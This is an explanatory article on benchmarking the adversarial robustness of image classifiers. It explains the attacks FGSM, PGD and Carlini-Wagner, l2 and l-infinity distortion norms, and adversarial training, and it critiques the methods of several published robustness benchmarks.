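# Benchmarking adversarial robustness across network architectures: distortion, success rate and transferability

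## Adversarial examples and the terms for measuring them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "fire truck". The accurate ones are neural networks, and someone who knows how can change the label they return by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called these altered pictures *adversarial examples*. When they added a faint pattern to each of several photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network, had classified correctly, AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich.

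Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to this kind of tampering. A robustness benchmark runs the same attacks on several networks and compares how well each resists them. The result depends heavily on what "slightly" means and on how good the attack was, so both need exact definitions before the networks can be meaningfully ranked.

### What a classifier computes

A picture reaches the network as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network turns this list $x$ into one score per class, the *logits* $Z(x)$. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, and people read these as probabilities:

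$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}, \qquad C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i .$$

The label $C(x)$ is simply the class with the highest score.

The function also contains parameters $\theta$, often millions of numbers, whose values are learned during training. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Standard training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

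An attacker can instead hold $\theta$ fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. This gradient, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Together, the entries give the direction in which the loss rises fastest for a step of fixed length. The gradient of a single logit likewise gives the direction in which that logit changes fastest. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds all the entries in one pass.

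An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Choosing the change deliberately makes it much more effective than random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. Changes of about 0.06, computed for one specific network, made that network get every image wrong.

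Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes suffice. Suppose a score is $w^\top x$, and an attacker may change each of the $n$ input values by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score the most, the attacker moves each value by $\epsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The score then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.1 and changes of 0.03, changing one typical value moves the score by 0.003, but changing all of them moves it by about 9. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same attack to work.

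### Norms and budgets

The *distortion* is the size of the change between the original $x$ and the adversarial $x'$, and a norm measures it. Two norms do most of the work in this field:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| .$$

The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many other values change too.

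In a grey image of four pixels, changing one pixel by 0.1 gives a distortion of 0.1 in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. Changing all four pixels by 0.05 gives an l2 distortion of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.05^2} = 0.1$, but an l-infinity distortion of 0.05. The two changes are therefore the same size in the l2 norm, while the first is twice as large as the second in the l-infinity norm.

A *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$, is the largest distortion an attack may use. The most common one for small images is an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attack change every stored value in the image at once, each by up to 8. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

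Papers report the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ on different scales, so its value is hard to interpret without knowing the pixel range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses $\epsilon = 8$ for the budget that others write as 8/255, but $\epsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST, on the scale from 0 to 1.

A budget in one norm also has no exact equivalent in another. The public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5 for images of 3,072 values. An attack that changes every value by the full l-infinity budget has an l2 distortion of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the l2 budget but is about 16 times the l-infinity budget. Robustness under one norm is therefore a different property from robustness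 under the other, though the two may well occur together in practice.

Robustness tests are meaningful only if the perturbation budget is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which defeats any classifier. Croce and colleagues use budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that neither norm matches human vision very closely. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can produce a large distortion in both norms, though a person would hardly notice the change.

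### How attacks work

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has neither, and must either query the model or build the adversarial example on another network and hope that it also fools the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the second method against a phone camera app in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They made an adversarial image of a washing machine without access to the app's model, printed it and pointed the phone at the print, which the app misclassified. Benchmarks mostly use white-box attacks, since a network that resists a fully informed attacker should also resist a less informed one.

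Attacks also differ in their goal. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and a *targeted* attack only if it gives one label chosen in advance. The untargeted goal is easier, and on a dataset with many similar classes it can be almost trivial. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a classifier mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also ran attacks that targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the picture, so a successful attack might cause a dog to be labelled as an aeroplane.

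Goodfellow and colleagues turned their weighted-sum argument into an attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss on the correct label $y$. The targeted version instead moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss on the target label $t$. Suppose the gradient on a four-pixel image is $(0.9, -0.02, 0.3, -1.5)$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The untargeted change is then $(0.05, -0.05, 0.05, -0.05)$. The second pixel hardly affects the loss but still moves the full 0.05, because an l-infinity budget limits only the largest change to any pixel, so moving this one as far as the others uses no more of the budget. The attack then clips any value outside the range 0 to 1.

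If the loss really were linear around $x$, FGSM would be the best possible attack within an l-infinity budget. It isn't, and the gradient at the original picture can be a poor guide a few steps away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the step with a smaller size $\alpha$, which gives the *iterative* FGSM, or I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\Big).$$

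Each round computes the gradient at the current image, takes a small step, and clips any pixel value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range. On the 0 to 255 scale, they used a step size of $\alpha = 1$ and ten rounds for $\epsilon = 8$.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is the general name for methods that step along the gradient, then project back to the nearest allowed point. With an l-infinity budget, the projection is the same value-by-value clipping used in I-FGSM, so the two attacks are nearly identical. The main difference in practice is that Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within the budget, which allows them to restart the attack many times from different points and keep the best result. Step sizes also vary. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a comparison of 18 networks, used $T$ steps of size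 $\epsilon/T$, which together cannot exceed the budget. In training, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Those steps could move a value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget.

### Networks and datasets

A network's *architecture* is the kinds of layers it has, how many there are, and how they connect. Training sets the parameters, so two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently if they were trained differently. An *architecture family* is a set of networks of different sizes built from the same kind of block. The standard example is the ResNets, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Each ResNet block adds its input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. The ResNets tested on photographs in that paper have up to 152 layers.

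*Depth* is the number of layers, *width* the number of feature channels in each layer, and *model size* the number of trainable parameters. People often confuse these terms, and a "larger" network can mean a deeper or a wider one. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) kept a ResNet at 40 layers and multiplied its width by 2, 4 and 8, which raised the parameter count from 0.6 million to 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameter count because it doubles both the inputs and the outputs of each layer, whereas adding blocks raises the count only in proportion to the number of blocks. Their 40-layer network at width 4 has nearly as many parameters as a thin ResNet of 1,001 layers (10.2 million).

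All of these are *convolutional* networks. Each layer combines only neighbouring values, so a feature draws on a small window of the picture, which widens from layer to layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *vision transformer*, which cuts the picture into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. A vision transformer has to learn from data most of the spatial structure that is built into a convolutional network.

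Most comparisons use images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing. The version of ImageNet used for the yearly recognition challenge is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, and robustness studies generally attack validation images instead. CIFAR-10 takes much less computation to work with, which matters when every test image needs its own attack.

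### Adversarial training

Standard training minimises the average loss on ordinary pictures and puts no direct pressure on what happens right next to them. *Adversarial training* does, by training on adversarial examples that it generates along the way. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

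The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most for each picture. The outer minimum is the training, which finds parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the procedure runs PGD against the current network and then updates the parameters on the altered pictures with their correct labels.

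If the inner maximum were found exactly, a low enough loss would guarantee that no change within the budget fools the network on the training pictures. PGD only approximates this maximum, and training with a weaker attack can fail to make the network robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the networks adapted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

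Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, which is its *clean accuracy*. Its *robust accuracy*, the share of all test images still classified correctly under attack within the budget, was 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. The network and budget were the same in both tests, so the ten-point difference is due to the attack.

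### The question a benchmark answers

A comparative benchmark uses a stated measure to compare how hard several networks are to fool. For instance, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images at an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

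The choice of distortion measure alone can determine which classifier ranks as more robust. Two toy classifiers for the earlier four-pixel image illustrate this. The first depends on a single pixel and changes its label once that pixel shifts by 0.1. The second adds up all four pixels and changes its label once the sum shifts by 0.2. Moving each pixel by 0.05 achieves this with the smallest l2 and l-infinity distortion. The two classifiers tie at 0.1 by smallest l2 distortion, but the first is twice as robust by smallest l-infinity distortion. An attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 therefore succeeds on the second and fails on the first.

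## Choosing the networks, images and attacks to compare

Like the choice of norm, the choice of networks, images or attacks can change a robustness ranking.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, made an early comparison on ImageNet. They used eight publicly available convolutional networks: AlexNet, two VGG networks (plain stacks of small filters, 16 and 19 layers deep), two versions of GoogLeNet from different groups, and ResNets of 50, 101 and 152 layers. They selected 10,000 training images, ten per class, that all eight networks classified correctly.

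They attacked every image on every network with three methods, each time looking for the smallest step that changed the label. The first was the fast gradient sign method without a fixed limit on the perturbation. The second followed the raw gradient, so it changed influential pixels more than unimportant ones. The third, called hot/cold, lowered the score of the correct class and raised the score of the closest competing class. They then tested each network's adversarial examples on the other seven.

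Testing on training images is a weakness because the networks had already learned the labels of these images. A network that fits its training set very closely might resist attacks better on those images than on new ones.

### The 18 networks of the 2018 study

Two years later, Su and colleagues compared 18 networks from seven families, using validation images instead. They took the accuracies in their table of networks from the documentation of public model collections.

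| Family | Network | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlexNet | 60 | 56.9 |
| VGG | VGG 16 | 138 | 71.5 |
| | VGG 19 | 144 | 71.1 |
| Inception | Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet) | 6.7 | 69.8 |
| | Inception-v2 | 11.3 | 73.9 |
| | Inception-v3 | 23.9 | 78.0 |
| | Inception-v4 | 42.9 | 80.2 |
| | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56.1 | 80.4 |
| ResNet | ResNet-v2-50 | 25.7 | 75.6 |
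| | ResNet-v2-101 | 44.8 | 77.0 |
| | ResNet-v2-152 | 60.6 | 77.8 |
| DenseNet | DenseNet-121 | 8.2 | 74.9 |
| | DenseNet-169 | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| | DenseNet-161 | 29.0 | 77.6 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet-0.25-128 | 0.5 | 41.5 |
| | MobileNet-0.50-160 | 1.4 | 59.1 |
| | MobileNet-1.0-224 | 4.3 | 70.9 |
| NASNet | NASNet | 88.9 | 82.7 |

Top-1 accuracy is clean accuracy when only the network's first guess counts. Inception networks run filters of several sizes side by side, and DenseNets connect every layer in a block to all the others. MobileNets split each convolution into two steps that need less computation, so they can run on phones. NASNet uses blocks found by an automated search.

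The MobileNet names give the network's width and its input size, so MobileNet-0.25-128 has a quarter of the full width and takes images 128 pixels across. Su and colleagues mistakenly list the input sizes 128, 160 and 224 as layer counts.

The choice of networks limits how well the study can separate the effects of family, size and accuracy. AlexNet and NASNet are the only members of their families, so their scores could reflect the family or just the one network. In the Inception, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet families, every larger network is also more accurate, so a trend with size inside one of these families is also a trend with accuracy. Some pairs from different families help separate size from accuracy. For example, AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 both have about 60 million parameters, but their accuracies differ by 21 percentage points.

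### The attacks in the 2018 study

Su and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 validation images to use for every network. For each network, they dropped the images it misclassified and attacked the rest with three goals: any wrong label, a randomly chosen label, and the label to which the network gave the lowest probability.

Su and colleagues used WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that organises ImageNet's classes, to check that the least likely label had little to do with the correct one. They counted two labels as unrelated if more than five steps separated them in the hierarchy. By this measure, 96.6% of Inception-v1's least likely labels were unrelated to the correct ones. Each network has its own least likely label, so attacks on two networks can have different targets for the same picture, which complicates the comparison.

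They used four attack algorithms. Two were FGSM and its iterative version, I-FGSM. The third was the attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually called C&W, which treats the search for an adversarial example $x'$ with target label $t$ as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \; \lambda f(x',t) + \|x'-x\|_2^2, \qquad f(x',t) = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

The function $f$ measures how far the target class's logit in $Z$ is below the highest other logit. If the highest other logit is 8 and the target's is 5, then $f$ is 3, and the attack can lower the total by closing this gap. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops falling once the two logits are equal, and the attack can then lower the total only by reducing the distortion. With $\kappa = 10$, $f$ keeps falling until the target's logit is 10 above the highest other logit. The fourth algorithm, EAD-L1, adds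 a penalty $\beta\|x'-x\|_1$ on the sum of the absolute changes, which favours changing fewer values.

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the attack can distort the image to reach the target. If it is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the attack distorts the image more than necessary. Su and colleagues therefore used binary search to find the best value, and did the same for the budget $\epsilon$ of I-FGSM.

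A successful attack only gives an upper limit on the smallest distortion that fools a network, because a better attack might find a smaller one. Su and colleagues therefore also computed the CLEVER score, which estimates a lower limit without running an attack. Suppose the correct class's logit is 6 higher than the target's, and this lead can shrink by at most 20 per unit of l2 distance. Then no change with an l2 norm below 0.3 can close the gap. CLEVER estimates how fast the lead can shrink from gradients at sampled points around the picture, so the score is not a guaranteed lower limit. It also takes a lot of computation, and Su and colleagues computed it for only 100 of the 1,000 pictures.

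Finally, they tried each network's adversarial examples on the 17 others. This gives 18 × 17 = 306 pairs, counting each direction separately because examples may transfer better one way than the other.

### Which pictures each network faces

Excluding the images that a network already misclassifies is reasonable, because an untargeted attack only aims to cause a misclassification, but it gives each network a different test set. Based on the published accuracies, about 827 of the 1,000 images would remain for NASNet and about 415 for the smallest MobileNet, and those 415 are probably easier to classify.

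Averaging distortion over the pictures each network classifies correctly can bias the comparison. Suppose that the MobileNet and NASNet both need a distortion of 0.04 to be fooled on 400 easy pictures, and that NASNet also classifies 400 harder pictures correctly but needs a distortion of only 0.01 to be fooled on those. The MobileNet's average is 0.04 and NASNet's is 0.025, so NASNet looks less robust, although the two networks are equally hard to fool on every picture that both get right. This bias is a problem when studying whether more accurate networks are less robust, because it makes accurate networks look fragile.

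Su and colleagues repeated the targeted I-FGSM and C&W attacks on the 327 pictures that all 18 networks classified correctly, apparently to compare the networks on the same pictures, and reported consistent trends. However, the selection depends largely on the weakest networks, and adding another weak one could shrink the set. A ranking on pictures that even a tiny MobileNet classifies correctly may not hold on harder ones.

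The smaller set also gives noisier estimates. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 2.8 with 327.

A common set also helps with transfer tests. Rozsa and colleagues used only pictures that the target model classified correctly, so any error on the adversarial version must come from the change. If the experimenter checks only the source model, the target model may already misclassify some of the originals.

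A benchmark can also keep all the images and count any that a network misclassifies before an attack as failures at zero distortion, as robust accuracy does. Every network is then scored on the same images, but its clean accuracy becomes part of its robustness score.

### Networks with different input sizes

Each network takes pictures of a fixed size. NASNet uses 331 by 331 pixels and the smallest MobileNet uses 128 by 128, so NASNet receives 6.7 times as many values. This affects the l2 norm, which adds up changes over the whole picture. If every value changes by 0.01, the l2 distortion is about 5.7 for NASNet and 2.2 for the MobileNet.

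To make the comparison fair, Su and colleagues divided the l2 distortion by the number of pixels, which overcorrects. When the change per value stays the same, the l2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values, so the divisor should be the square root too. After their division, the same change per value comes out 2.6 times smaller on NASNet than on the MobileNet. Since NASNet is also the most accurate network in the table, this again makes more accurate networks look less robust. The l-infinity norm avoids the problem because it needs no correction for image size.

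Input size also complicates transfer tests. Su and colleagues found that resizing an adversarial example can make it much less effective on the target model, so they cropped the image's centre when the target model took smaller inputs and added a white border when it took larger ones. Cropping from 331 to 128 pixels across keeps only 15% of the image's area, and a network could easily misclassify what is left for reasons unrelated to the attack.

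Rozsa and colleagues had a much milder version of this problem, because only AlexNet had a different input size, 227 pixels instead of 224. They fine-tuned it at the smaller size for one pass through the training set so that all eight networks could take the same images.

### Aligned training or the best available models

The networks in the 2018 study were also trained with different recipes. A recipe includes the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters), the number of passes through the data, and the augmentation (random crops, flips and other changes to the training images). A difference in robustness between two networks may therefore come from their recipes. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier comparisons, including that of Su and colleagues, for ignoring this and so possibly overestimating the effect of architecture.

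The RobustART benchmark uses one training recipe for 49 architectures from 15 families. These include convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which, like vision transformers, cut the image into patches but mix them with fully connected layers. Every network trains for at most 100 passes through ImageNet, with the same augmentation and batch size.

RobustART only partly aligns training settings across architectures. Tang and colleagues trained the convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent but used a different optimiser, AdamW, for the transformers and Mixers, which fail to train properly otherwise. Weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and learning rate also differ between these two groups. A difference between two ResNets in RobustART is therefore better evidence of the effect of architecture than a difference between a ResNet and a transformer.

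For finer comparisons, Tang and colleagues sampled 1,200 smaller networks from three "supernets", large networks that contain many possible subnetworks. Half of the sample varied freely in size. In the other half, they changed one feature at a time, such as depth or input size. They also switched 11 training techniques on and off for a few architectures. All this took about 20 years of GPU time.

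A common training recipe also doesn't suit every architecture equally well. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, reached a clean accuracy of 66.7% under the aligned recipe and 75.1% under one designed for such transformers. The aligned comparison shows how the networks perform when all are trained with the same recipe, but few people who wanted a good transformer would use that recipe.

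Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, objected to RobustART on these grounds: aligned settings lead to inferior models and leave out the state of the art. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 models built on 25 network designs, among them ResNets, several kinds of transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional family that borrows design ideas from transformers. The models fall into these groups:

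- 24 with standard training on ImageNet
- 9 with pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million pictures
- 3 with self-supervised pre-training, which learns from pictures without labels
- 12 that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained themselves
- 7 adversarially trained models from other groups

This is closer to what someone choosing a model would find, but it makes causes harder to separate. The largest Swin transformer, for instance, has no version with plain standard training. If it beats a standard ResNet, the reason could be its architecture, its size or the extra data. Adversarial training takes too much compute to run on every network, so Liu and colleagues left out the VGGs and DenseNets. The adversarially trained models also differ in the perturbation budget used in training. Liu and colleagues used an l-infinity budget of 4/255 for theirs, while one ResNet-152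 from another group used 16/255.

ARES-Bench is most useful for comparing training methods on the same architecture. It includes five versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training, one with self-supervised pre-training and three with adversarial training. RobustART is better designed for isolating the effect of architecture, at least among its convolutional networks.

The two benchmarks also calculate accuracy under attack differently. In RobustART, Tang and colleagues count only the pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack, and report the share it still classifies correctly. In ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues ran their white-box attacks on 1,000 random validation pictures and plotted the accuracy on all of them against the perturbation budget. A network that classifies 80% of pictures correctly without an attack and 40% under attack would score 50% in RobustART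 and 40% on an ARES-Bench curve.

### Taking the attack's settings out of the score

Poorly chosen attack settings, such as the step size or number of steps, can make a network look robust. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) complained in *ROBIC* that papers rarely specify these settings, and that no two papers seem to report the same statistics for the same attack, model and images.

RoBIC, the benchmark by Maho and colleagues, aims to remove this arbitrariness with a "best effort mode", in which the experimenter looks for the settings that fool the network with the least distortion on each picture. The binary search of Su and colleagues does this for a single setting. Searching over many settings quickly takes a lot of computation, so Maho and colleagues looked for fast attacks that get close to their best result with little tuning. They chose one white-box attack and one black-box attack,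 the latter using only the predicted label and up to 5,000 queries per picture.

They ran both on 16 models and 1,000 ImageNet validation images, all at 224 by 224 pixels. The models include four versions of one EfficientNet architecture and three of ResNet-50, each trained differently.

RoBIC also measures distortion on the final image, after rounding every value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Some networks rescale their inputs to run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the size of the same change when it is measured on the rescaled inputs. Maho and colleagues divide the l2 norm by the square root of the number of values, so a change of 3 in every value gives a distortion of 3 at any image size.

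The benchmark's weakness is that it uses only one attack of each kind. The trials that Maho and colleagues report for choosing the two attacks all use EfficientNet. If another attack works better on a different architecture, the benchmark will overrate that architecture's robustness, however carefully the two attacks are tuned.

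## Distortion: the smallest change that fools a network

Su and colleagues scored each network mainly by how far an attack had to move a picture before the label changed. The quantity behind this score is the *minimum distortion*. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, it is the distance to the nearest picture that the network $C$ labels differently:

$$d_p(x) = \min\big\{\|x'-x\|_p \;:\; x' \in [0,1]^n,\; C(x') \neq y\big\}.$$

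The subscript $p$ stands for the norm, here 2 or infinity. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes $C(x') = t$. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima over all wrong labels, so a targeted attack never has a smaller minimum distortion than an untargeted one.

A network's score is then the mean or median of $d_p$ over the test pictures. The median is easy to interpret because it is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, *AttackBench*, 2024).

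The choice of target can reverse a ranking of networks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran the C&W attack on three ImageNet networks with 100 images and three kinds of target. One kind, the runner-up, is the wrong label with the highest probability. The table gives the mean l2 distortions.

| Network | Runner-up label | Random label | Least likely label |
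|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.628 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.647 | 0.767 |
| MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.603 | 0.837 |

Of the three networks, Inception-v3 is the hardest to fool into predicting the runner-up label and the easiest to fool into predicting the least likely one. The differences for random labels are small enough to be noise, but Su and colleagues used random labels for their main distortion results.

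### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.6, a closer one may still exist. Ruling that out requires checking every picture within that distance, and Weng and colleagues note that the exact methods for doing this work only on very small networks.

An attack can find a distortion much larger than the true minimum. With random targets on ResNet-50, Weng and colleagues measured a mean l2 distortion of 0.647 with C&W and 2.098 with I-FGSM. In the l-infinity norm, I-FGSM had the smaller distortion, 0.012 compared with 0.025 for C&W. Each attack does well in the norm it was built for, but its distortion in the other norm is a poor estimate of the minimum. The safest estimate for a picture is the smallest distortion that any attack has found, which Cinà and colleagues take over more than 100 attacks.

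A loose upper limit on the minimum distortion harms a ranking mainly when it is looser for some networks than for others. If an attack finds the true minimum on one network and twice the minimum on another, the second network looks twice as robust as it is.

### How the Carlini-Wagner attack searches

The C&W attack minimises $\lambda f(x',t) + \|x'-x\|_2^2$, where $f$ is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest other logit. The two terms conflict because closing the gap in logits requires changing the original picture.

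Suppose the target trails by 3, and moving the picture by an l2 distance $d$ closes the gap at a rate of 10 per unit. Until the gap closes at $d = 0.3$, the total is

$$\lambda(3 - 10d) + d^2,$$

which falls as $d$ grows only while $d < 5\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the attack stops at a distance of 0.1 with a gap of 2 left, so it fails. It needs a $\lambda$ of at least 0.06 to reach 0.3. In this simple case a larger $\lambda$ does no harm, since past 0.3 only the distance term remains and pulls the picture back. On a real network the search is inexact. A large $\lambda$ makes the early steps chase the target label with little regard for distance, and the attack may settle on an adversarial example that is farther away than necessary.

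Su and colleagues' released code, *Adversarial Survey*, shows how they searched for $\lambda$. An example command starts $\lambda$ at 0.01. The program multiplies $\lambda$ by 10 after each failure until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. In the simple case above, it would try 0.01 (failure), 0.1 (success), 0.055 (failure) and 0.0775 (success), closing in on 0.06. The command allows nine values of $\lambda$ for every picture and target, with up to 1,000 gradient steps each. The program keeps the successful picture closest to the original, whichever step produced it.

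The attack also has to keep pixel values in the valid range, which is −0.5 to 0.5 in the code. It writes each pixel value as $\tanh(w)/2$ and adjusts $w$ freely, instead of clipping pixel values as I-FGSM does. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, no value of $w$ can produce an invalid pixel.

The confidence margin $\kappa$ sets how far the target's logit must lead before $f$ stops falling. It should be 0 for measuring minimum distortion, because any positive margin forces the attack past the point where the label changes. The same positive margin is also harder to reach on some networks than on others. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 changes none of its labels or minimum distortions, but it turns a lead of 4 into a lead of 40. Su and colleagues encountered this problem with MobileNet-0.50-160. At $\kappa = 40$ the attack almost never succeeded on it, although by distortion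 it was one of the most vulnerable networks in the study.

### The elastic-net attack and the search over budgets

The elastic-net attack, EAD-L1, adds an l1 penalty to the C&W objective, with a weight of $\beta = 0.001$ in the released code. In the earlier four-pixel image, changing one pixel by 0.1 and changing all four by 0.05 have the same l2 norm, but their l1 norms are 0.1 and 0.2, so the penalty is smaller for the single-pixel change.

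After each gradient step, the program moves every changed value 0.001 back towards the original and resets any value within 0.001 of it, so a change of 0.004 shrinks to 0.003 and a change of 0.0006 disappears. Gradient steps on the C&W objective alone would leave many tiny changes. Among the successful pictures, the program keeps the one with the smallest l1 distortion. Su and colleagues used this attack for success rates and transfer tests, and took their main distortion results from C&W for the l2 norm and I-FGSM for l-infinity.

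I-FGSM needs an extra search because it works within a fixed budget $\epsilon$ and has no term that rewards small changes. The program doubles $\epsilon$ after a failure and halves it after a success until both have occurred, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the remaining range. If a picture needs a budget of 0.013 and the search starts at 0.02, the next budgets are 0.01, 0.015, 0.0125 and 0.01375. Nine tries narrow the range to less than 0.0001.

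Weng and colleagues instead chose the best of eight fixed budgets, the smallest of which was 0.01. With the runner-up class as the target, I-FGSM gave mean l-infinity distortions of 0.010 or 0.011 for all three ImageNet networks. C&W found 0.006 on MobileNet, although it isn't designed for this norm, so the list of budgets had hidden a real difference between the networks.

Binary search assumes that an attack that fails at one budget also fails at every smaller one. This is true of a perfect attack but can fail for real ones. Su and colleagues found that targeted FGSM succeeded less often as $\epsilon$ grew. I-FGSM takes steps of size $\epsilon/T$, so its steps get coarser as the budget grows. The search may therefore discard smaller budgets at which the attack would have worked.

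Failed attacks can also bias the mean distortion. They give no distortion to average, so the released code takes the mean over successful attacks only. Suppose 90 pictures need a distortion of 0.02 and 10 need 0.2. The true mean is 0.038, but if the attack fails on the 10 hard pictures, the reported mean is 0.02 and the network looks weaker than it is. If failures are counted as infinite distortion, the median is 0.02 whether or not the attack succeeds on the hard pictures. The bias in the 2018 distortions should be small, since Su and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100% for the attacks used to measure them.

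### Comparing pictures of different sizes

Su and colleagues write that they divided l2 distortions by the number of pixels, which would make networks with large inputs look less robust. In the released code, the input sizes vary less than the networks' names suggest. All three MobileNets take pictures 224 pixels wide, including the two whose names include 128 and 160. AlexNet takes 227, the ResNets and the later Inception networks take 299, and NASNet takes 331. The bias between NASNet and the smallest MobileNet would be a factor of 1.48, rather than the 2.6 expected from a width of 128. It would still matter, because the five most accurate networks all take pictures at least 299 pixels wide. The accuracies listed for the two smaller MobileNets are those of versions with smaller inputs, so they may also be wrong for the networks that Su and colleagues attacked.

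Dividing the *squared* norm by the number of pixels would remove the bias, because the squared norm grows in proportion to the number of pixels when the change per value stays the same. It would also make a network that needs twice the distortion score four times as high. Su and colleagues may have used the squared norm in this way. Their C&W program minimises it but logs the plain norm, and none of the released scripts divides either one by the number of pixels.

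The published numbers don't settle the matter either. Weng and colleagues' mean of 0.595 for Inception-v3 allows a rough check, if the attacks in the two studies were about equally strong:

- The plain norm divided by the 89,401 pixels gives 6.7 millionths.
- The plain norm divided by the 268,203 colour values gives 2.2 millionths.
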